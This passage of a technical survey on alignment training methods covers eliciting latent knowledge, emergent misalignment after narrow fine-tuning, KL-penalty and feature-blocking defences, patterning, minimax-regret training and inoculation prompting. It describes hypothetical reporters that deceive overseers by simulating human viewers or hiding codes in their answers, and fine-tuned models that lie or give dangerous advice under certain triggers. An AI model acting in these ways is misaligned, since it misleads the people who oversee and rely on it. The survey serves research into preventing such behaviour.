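Some proposals limited how many of the predictor's variables a reporter could read. If the reporter chooses the variables, the careful thief causes the same problem as before. If the designers fix them in advance, the method fails when the predictor stores facts in no predictable order, because the designers can't know which variables will hold the fact about the diamond. Giving each reporter a random selection doesn't help if honest translation needs many more variables than human simulation, because almost any selection large enough for honest translation will also be enough for human simulation.

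Another proposal compresses the predictor's state so that it still answers questions but no longer reveals what people will see. A possible counterexample is that the most efficient compression runs the human simulator first and stores only its conclusions. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a network could do this with little computation, so the counterexample relies on the additional pessimistic assumption that it can.

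### Rewarding informative answers

Two worlds can produce the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where the camera has been hacked. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. Designers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict.

A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It picks a world that a person would consider possible after watching the video and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary from case to case but have no useful connection to where the diamond is.

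Several entrants proposed excluding random answers by rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. Restricting it to a few standard answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder, but it could still encode information in details that people can't check, in an extreme case by inventing a series of facts about the far side of the Moon. Avoiding irrelevant questions would block that code, but people often can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera either, so a reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

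The reverse idea is to penalise a reporter if another system can easily adapt it to predict people. The counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so that it still answers questions but nobody can extract its model of people. If the original simulator is much shorter and faster than the direct translator, the scrambled version can be too.

### Comparing answers across cases

People can also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious to a viewer in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a viewer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that defeats this test by working out which checks people can perform and giving answers that pass them all. The effort this takes depends mainly on how people reason, so with a complicated enough predictor it could still take less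 effort than translation. They thought this objection far from conclusive, because a good set of checks might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

One prize-winning proposal is to favour continuity by penalising abrupt changes in answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two camera frames. The direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. The penalty would catch this switch if similar events always had similar representations inside the predictor. But a predictor might store the world as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's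 answers would then have to change abruptly too.

Another proposal alters the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, reruns the rest of the prediction, and asks people whether the new answers make sense together. A dishonest reporter could check one part of the state for alterations, decode any it found as a fact, and simulate the answers of a person assuming that fact. The smallest alteration that changes the answer would then be one that encodes such a fact, and the new answers would look sensible together.

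### Tying the reporter to its predictor

A translator works only if the predictor's variables have the meanings it relies on, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking that it has the right predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. It has to store a description of the predictor, but that description may be short, just as a few physical laws are enough to simulate a huge number of atoms.

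Other entrants hoped to start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and then make it more powerful in small steps, rewarding the reporter at each step for changing as little as possible. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, one predictor might track individual cells and another might track gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. A predictor that tracks cells could begin tracking gliders for a small part of its forecast. To translate that part honestly, the reporter would have to learn a whole new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for it might be a smaller change.

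In the last family of proposals, the predictor passes some of its computation to an assistant that reasons as people do. An accurate description of the situation should help the assistant do useful work. But the predictor could instead describe a fictional room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The assistant would work out the computer's output while holding beliefs about the room that have nothing to do with the real vault.

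### Evidence from trained networks

Christiano and colleagues accept any possible counterexample, however unlikely, so their objections don't show that these penalties would fail on an ordinary network. Many of the counterexamples need a predictor so unlike a person that simulating the person is easier than translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may be closer to ours than such a predictor's would be, though nobody can be sure this will remain true of more capable systems.

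The arguments for and against these penalties are theoretical. Christiano and colleagues defend this approach because they can examine many methods in the time one experiment takes, and because the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the problems. The bracket experiments give some indirect evidence about weight decay, which Christiano and colleagues list among the possible complexity penalties. The rule that weight decay favoured in those experiments depended on the number of layers, which is a reason not to expect a general preference for simplicity to pick out the honest reporter.

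To test the other penalties, experimenters need to know the truth in cases where the people labelling the data would be fooled. A team could build a simulated vault, record where the diamond really is, and train reporters on break-ins that people can follow, some with a penalty and some without. Checking the reporters' answers against the hidden records would show which ones stay accurate when the camera is misleading. Even a good result might not carry over to real cameras, a concern the Alignment Research Center raises about training in simulation. For fine-tuned language models, researchers have tested a more modest penalty, which discourages changes in behaviour outside the task.

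## Penalising change outside the task during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data demonstrate one task and usually contain nothing about the rest of a model's behaviour, so models that behave very differently elsewhere can fit the data equally well. For example, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also began praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

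A model can fit such a dataset in two ways. It can learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, which is the narrow solution, or it can learn to misbehave on many subjects, which is the broad one. Few designers want either, but researchers treat the narrow solution as the intended one because it gives a demanding test of whether training can change one behaviour and leave the others alone. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since the data need not look dangerous. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that even examples of unpopular aesthetic tastes can cause broad misbehaviour.

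### A KL penalty on other domains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues set out to train the narrow solution. They first fine-tuned a chat model in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice from other domains didn't confine the misalignment to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Eliminating the broad misalignment took about twelve good examples for every bad one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

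What worked was a penalty on change outside medicine. Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the medical examples into parallel ones about other subjects, such as finance, each with a good and a bad answer. During fine-tuning, they compared the model's output probabilities on these examples with those of the original chat model. The combined loss is

L(w) = L_med(w) + β × average of KL(p_w, p₀) over the other-domain examples

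Here L_med is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, p_w and p₀ are the next-word probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence that Scherlis and Belrose used to decide whether two networks are equivalent. It is close to zero for small changes and grows quickly for large ones. If the original model gives a harmful word a probability of 1%, raising it to 2% gives a KL of about 0.004, while raising it to 40% gives about 1.2.

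The penalised model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions. The method worked in three set-ups, each of which changed one layer in the middle of a 48-layer model. One trained a single vector added to the layer's activations (its internal signals). The other two trained LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which are small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights.

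A penalty that is too weak can leave the broad solution in the model at a strength too low to show. Some models trained with lower values of β also scored 0% on the general questions, but emergent misalignment appeared when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuned parameters by a factor larger than one. With a higher β, scaling up the parameters no longer produced it. This test needs no further training, so a team can easily add it to its checks on a fine-tuned model.

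### Why training prefers the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions in each of the three set-ups:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each solution's parameters to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
- **Stability.** They replaced the parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x, and increased ε. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
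- **Removal of the penalty.** They started from the narrow solution, set β to zero and continued training on the medical data. The model went back to the broad solution and became misaligned in general.

The broad solution therefore has the small norm that weight decay would favour and the tolerance to noise that a preference for flatness would favour. But the efficiency result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soligo and colleagues found the narrow solution by adding a second term to the loss, and a model trained on two terms will usually do worse on the first.

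The removal test is harder to dismiss. If the narrow solution had its own basin in the ordinary loss landscape, the model should have stayed there after the penalty was removed. It returned to the broad solution, which suggests that the penalty was holding it on a slope. Kaczér and colleagues call the defence fragile because a little further training without the penalty brings the broad behaviour back. A developer who hands over a narrowly trained model can't assume that it will stay narrow if someone else continues the training.

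The broad solution's outputs diverged from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, which helps to explain the results of other defences. This is unsurprising on general questions, where the penalty applied, but it was also true on medical questions. A broadly misaligned model has apparently changed more than the medical examples require, even in its answers about medicine.

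### What a conditional rule costs

A model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medicine, which seems odd. One proposed explanation is that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and it incurs a high loss whenever it misclassifies one.

The loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the broad model gives every word of the bad advice a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. The narrow model gives 98% of the words a higher probability, 0.95, but on the other 2% it misclassifies the question and gives the bad advice a probability of 0.001. The loss on each of those words is 6.9, which makes the narrow model's average loss 0.188, higher than the broad model's.

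The narrow model can have a higher loss than the broad model without making any outright mistakes, even though language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. For example, a question about an aching jaw might be medical or dental. If the narrow model is 95% sure that the question belongs to the bad-advice domain, it should lower the probability of bad advice from 0.9 to about 0.86, which raises its loss from 0.105 to 0.157. The broad model doesn't need this adjustment because it doesn't have to identify the domain.

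If this account is right, a narrow model's confidence in bad advice should fall as questions look less medical. Researchers could check this, but Soligo and colleagues had not measured it when they proposed the account. A rule without conditions is easy to learn only because the model already has some compact way to represent bad behaviour in general, and nobody knows quite why it does. Perhaps it is because people who behave badly in one way in the pretraining text often behave badly in others.

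### What the defences cost

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defence that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job. The company may not know which domains fine-tuning should leave unchanged, so the researchers computed the KL penalty on the training data itself. This penalty discourages every change, including the one the customer wants.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. A second language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. To measure the cost on a harmless task, they used algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction and so on had swapped meanings. The first three columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets:

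| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions | Correct on swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
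| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but it also halved the behaviour the data were meant to teach and stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all. The algebra is an extreme case, because its right answers contradict what the original model would say. On questions in Faroese, which the model had probably seen little of, the KL-penalised model scored 44.6%, slightly better than the 41.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

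The persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to evil behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues added it during training, so that training would shift the weights less towards that behaviour, and removed it afterwards. This gave the lowest general misalignment, but it hindered learning when they trained a smaller model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector at low strength, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy was only three points lower than with ordinary training.

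Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores still contrast with Soligo and colleagues' result, in which the penalised model learned the medical task about as well as an unpenalised one because the penalty applied only to other domains. However, their method requires someone to choose those domains in advance and write examples for them.

Another team compared seven ways of using a small set of such examples to prevent misalignment when training Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice. The set contained about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers to other questions. Adding them to the training data didn't prevent misalignment, and giving them enough extra weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty on them gave a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than more elaborate methods, such as removing the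 part of each training step that would affect the examples. With every method, better alignment came with some loss of task performance.

The KL penalty may have had an unfair advantage in this comparison. The model hadn't written the 300 answers, and some of them weren't especially good. Training on them teaches the model to copy them, including their flaws, while the KL penalty only uses them to compare the new model with the old. Using answers sampled from the original model would make the test fairer.

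A stronger penalty lowers accuracy on the task more. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this for a related problem, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on its outputs. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time and had nearly perfect accuracy on the task. Raising the KL penalty reduced misalignment to 3.6% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. A targeted penalty, which applied only when the model's activations drifted too far along the unwanted trait's direction, reduced misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Using it requires knowing which direction to monitor.

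### Mixing in benign data

The best all-round defence in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison was to mix a few well-chosen benign examples into the training data. They scored each candidate answer by how much less likely it was under deliberately misaligned models than under the original:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the original) / (loss under the original + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. Answers with high scores are ones that the broad solution predicts badly, so adding them raises its training loss. Many were refusals, which made the model incoherent on ordinary questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered those out. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the dataset under test, which suggests that a company could select one set of examples and reuse it for many customers.

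These benign examples made up only 5% of the training data, yet they worked where Soligo and colleagues' five good examples for every bad one did not. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that no single property of the benign data explains such disagreements. Much of the gap came from the evaluation. The standard benchmark uses short questions, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment.

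Benign data can also teach the model to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, misalignment rose to 25.0%. It was 22.3% even for a model trained on 20% insecure code.

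Another experiment fine-tuned a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, models fine-tuned on 10,000 good conversations after the harmful data still misbehaved on prompts with coding cues.

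*ContextLift* (2026) found larger effects with harmful professional advice. Adding general benign data cut misalignment on plain questions from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but one sentence mentioning the training domain raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Including the benign data twice made no difference.

These models have learned a conditional rule because their training data include benign examples. When all the data are harmful, adding a condition doesn't reduce the loss, and it increases the loss whenever the model is unsure whether the condition applies. Once the data include good answers to other questions, the unconditional rule gets those wrong, so adding a condition reduces the loss overall. But the data don't determine where the boundary should lie. "Misbehave when the prompt mentions the sea" fits the recipes as well as "misbehave in recipes for fish".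 A KL penalty on other domains has the same limitation, because it directly constrains the model only on the kinds of prompt that its examples cover.

### Which other domains to cover

When choosing prompts for the penalty, covering other prompts of the same type may matter more than covering other topics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's topic (medicine, finance or sport) from its task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily between topics within the same task than between tasks, although advice and tutoring affected each other strongly.

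If the pattern holds generally, a developer who fine-tunes on medical advice should prioritise advice on other subjects when choosing penalty examples. Soligo and colleagues used examples of this kind. The team that compared seven methods saw something similar when it trained a small model to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The model began confirming wrong answers too, and only examples about the same arithmetic protected against this, while examples of correcting users about capital cities did little.

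A developer can also estimate before training which prompts fine-tuning will affect most. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's activations for a prompt lay from the average for the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. The distance is probably still a good enough guide for choosing the prompts on which to penalise change.

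### Blocking internal features

A different approach penalises change in a few internal features that seem to drive the bad behaviour, whatever the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's (2026) version, *BLOCK-EM*, uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first let a copy of Llama-3.1-8B become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They looked for features whose activity had changed, then tested each one in both directions. Pushing the feature in the original model had to cause misalignment, and pushing it the other way in the misaligned copy had to reduce it. They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

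L = L_task + λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is a feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in the original model on the same text. For features that fall as a model becomes misaligned, z and z₀ swap places. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves past its original level in the harmful direction, so the model can otherwise change freely.

With a moderate penalty, emergent misalignment fell from 40% to 21%. A penalty 100 times stronger brought it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty largely avoided this incoherence. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on other kinds of harmful data. At one setting, averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by about 4% of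 its previous level. Penalising random features instead had little or no effect.

BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu took their KL method from Kaczér and colleagues. That comparison doesn't show whether blocking features is better than a penalty on other domains.

Misalignment gradually came back with further passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers, so that they couldn't learn to work around the block, didn't prevent this. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer, outside the 20 blocked features. A new search found other features at that layer with a similar effect, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

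One would expect this if the broad solution still has the lower loss. The penalty discourages one way of reaching that solution, and with longer training the model reaches it another way. A penalty on outputs is harder to get around because it applies however the model produces them, though only on the examples it covers. With either method, a team should test the model after the full length of training it plans to use.

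### Doubts about the measurements

Changing the learning rate during training, with no penalty or extra data, seems to do little to favour the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both the lower training loss and the better alignment score. The biggest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 2 points out of 100 on their largest set of questions, 320 about harmful subjects, and about 4 points on 200 everyday questions.

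No schedule therefore gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss. In general, the more closely a run fitted the harmful data, the more misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues point out that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum, and they tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset. Still, like the removal test, the result suggests that training needs some extra pressure to stay narrow. Stopping early isn't a reliable substitute. In ordinary task fine-tuning, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that alignment can drift substantially by the time a model has learned the task, and that a KL penalty reduces the drift.

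Other work questions how much of the reported effect comes from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove its misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. A developer who tests a repair with longer, more careful answers could easily mistake an effect of answer length for lasting alignment.

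Emergent misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This cut emergent misalignment by about half on average across their models and datasets. They also extracted the direction associated with misalignment from the activations of a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Defences that block a fixed direction or set of features may therefore fail on data unlike the data used to find them, although BLOCK-EM's features did carry over between the domains in its tests.

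Emergent misalignment still appears to be a real effect, since it occurs in many models and under many kinds of training, but these findings make small differences between defences hard to trust. Kaczér and colleagues' general misalignment rates, for example, come from eight questions, each asked in three formats. Zhang and colleagues saw gaps of 16 or 17 points between runs on the same set, which they attributed to the small number of questions. A model can also score near zero on these questions and still often be misaligned on longer prompts or on prompts that resemble the training data.

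## Changing the data, the prompts or the environments

Designers can change what the model trains on instead of adding a penalty. Most alignment methods already do this, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out. Instruction tuning and training on human preferences both change the data and affect the model's internal workings only indirectly.

The simplest change is to add examples for which the rival solutions give different answers. In the bracket task, a designer who intends the nested rule could add strings such as `())(` with the label False. A model that follows the equal-count rule and gives True a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.6 on each one. If 200 of the 200,000 training strings were of this kind, the extra loss would total about 920. By the free-energy formula, that would outweigh an LLC advantage of up to about 75 for the equal-count rule. A network might still memorise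 200 exceptions and keep the equal-count rule elsewhere, so the added strings should be numerous and varied.

Designers can't always find such examples or label them reliably. But a solution's LLC depends on the training data as well as the network, so the data can make one rule simpler or more complex than another even when every example fits both.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet use this dependence in a method they call patterning. It starts from trained networks that implement each rival. Around each network, they run the noisy gradient descent that gives LLC estimates, and record the loss on individual training examples as the weights move. The susceptibility of a solution to an example x is

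χₓ = −Cov(L(w), ℓₓ(w) − L(w))

where ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the noisy weights. Up to a constant factor, it estimates how much the solution's LLC would rise if x counted for slightly more in training.

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with a row for each solution and a column for each example. If dh lists small changes in how much each example counts, the LLCs change by approximately

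dμ = χ dh

Designers know which dμ they want, so they solve this equation for dh. With thousands of examples, the equation has many solutions, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest.

A case with two strings and invented susceptibilities shows the arithmetic:

| String | Nested solution | Equal-count solution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

To lower the nested solution's LLC by 1 and raise the equal-count solution's by 1, the designers make A count for 0.6 less and B for 0.2 more. These adjustments are proportional to the equal-count solution's susceptibility minus the nested solution's, which is −3 for A and 1 for B. Choosing adjustments this way is exact when the two solutions' susceptibility vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, as they are here. Wang and Murfet use it as an approximation for the bracket task.

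### Reweighting the bracket data

They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings, using 30 of the bracket transformers that Li and colleagues had trained. Then they compared the three models that most often gave the nested answer on the disputed strings with the three that gave it least. Two kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested:** a properly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())()))`. Adding these should make the nested rule more complex.
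- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two, and in which closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones, such as `))(())`. Adding these should make the equal-count rule more complex.

Both rules classify all of these strings as False, so the labels give no hint about which rule is right. For one new training set, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 of the original False strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. They trained 100 models on each set, combining ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders:

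| Training set | Mean accuracy on disputed strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost-equal strings | 0.497 |
| With almost-nested strings | 0.004 |

Accuracy here means giving the nested answer. With the almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule. The almost-equal strings made the nested rule more likely, but a designer who needed that rule would still have to train several models and test each one.

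The almost-equal strings also didn't work as planned. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to raise the LLC of equal-count solutions, but when they measured 15 of the original models on the new data, the LLC fell for all of them, and most for the nested ones. The strings had made the nested rule easier instead of making the equal-count rule harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for an equation that holds only for small changes.

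There may also be a simple reason. A model can reject most almost-equal strings by checking whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, which the nested rule requires anyway. The equal-count rule, however, has to count precisely enough to detect a difference of two. With hindsight, a designer might have thought of adding such strings without any theory, but patterning found them by measurement. Still, the wrong mechanism happened to have the intended effect here, and it might not do so on another task.

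The almost-nested strings had the larger effect, perhaps because they are rarer. Only about 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal, so adding almost-nested strings changes the training set more.

Wang and Murfet also tried patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to this circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming. Giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner. The reweighted models were somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

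Measuring enough susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, since the computation needed to measure a model grows roughly in proportion to its size, while the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its size. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. The method would still need an example of each rival to measure, and it would still rely on the assumption that SGD prefers the same solutions as a Bayesian learner.

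### Environments where the wrong goal fails

In reinforcement learning, designers can often generate new training situations, including ones where rival solutions lead to different behaviour, but it is hard to know which ones to generate. The mouse that headed for the corner had learned a proxy goal, meaning one that earns nearly as much reward as the true goal during training. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent competently pursues such a proxy in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies which training objectives allow goal misgeneralisation.

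They call each maze layout a level. Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of a policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, on level θ. The policy's regret on that level is then

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. They compare two objectives:

- **Maximum expected value:** find the policy with the highest average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. This is the standard objective.
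- **Minimax expected regret:** find the policy with the lowest regret on whichever distribution of levels is worst for it. In training, an adversary keeps looking for that distribution.

Suppose the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy earns less than the optimal reward on only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the optimum. In practice, training stops at an average reward within some ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with an agent that pursues the proxy. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward.

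Minimax regret rules this out, because the adversary is free to choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the same mouse has high regret. The agent can see the whole level, so an ideal policy has no regret anywhere. Any policy within ε of that ideal has regret at most ε on its worst level, and therefore on any mix of levels it encounters later. The guarantee holds whatever α is, and nobody has to identify the proxy goal in advance. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

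Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the two approaches in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so a mouse can learn to collect more keys than it needs. The share of levels that separate the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

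Standard training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until that share reached about 10%. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in the platform game CoinRun, so a share that works for one task may be too small for another.

The regret-based algorithms store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and train on those. One of them, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner task, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so with fewer. When ACCEL could use the exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze, it was very robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share of such levels.

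The results were less reliable when regret was estimated rather than calculated exactly. The practical algorithms replace the best possible reward on a level with the highest reward the agent has obtained there. Suppose the best possible reward is 1, the agent's record is 0.3 and it currently earns 0.2. Its true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1, so the algorithm may discard the level the agent most needs to train on. This seems to have happened in the key task, where agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests. In that task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels.

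The adversary also has to find the levels that matter. An algorithm that only replays levels can't use one it has never drawn, and robustness fell as the levels that matter became rarer. In another test, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal even when the original distribution contained no such levels, provided its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

This assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. If it is wrong on some of them, an adversary that selects levels for high regret could concentrate training on those errors. Checking whether a mouse has reached the cheese is easy, but in many language model tasks the unusual cases are also the hardest to score.

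### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Sometimes nearly all the training data show the unwanted behaviour alongside something the model should learn. For example, programming solutions may be written in good Python but cheat on the tests. Inoculation prompting trains the model on these examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then omits the instruction when the model is in use.

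In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

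This probably happens because the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Training raises the score of each correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it, the increase is about 100 times smaller with the instruction. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training still teaches them.

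Tan and colleagues' other experiments support this account. A prompt had to describe the bad behaviour to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors in the code didn't work. They also taught a smaller model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching prompt for Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

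Inoculation with a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. Soligo and colleagues obtained the same narrow solution with a KL penalty, but inoculation needs no examples from other domains.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained a model only on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training. In another task, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in training, and the test data reversed this pattern. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost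 to the misleading pattern.

They suggest choosing a prompt by checking, before training, how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour. Across four comparisons, the correlation between this strength and the prompt's later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter a great deal. In a task that taught models to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

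According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the technique also worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) by 75–90%. Anthropic has begun to use it to train Claude.

### When the behaviour comes back

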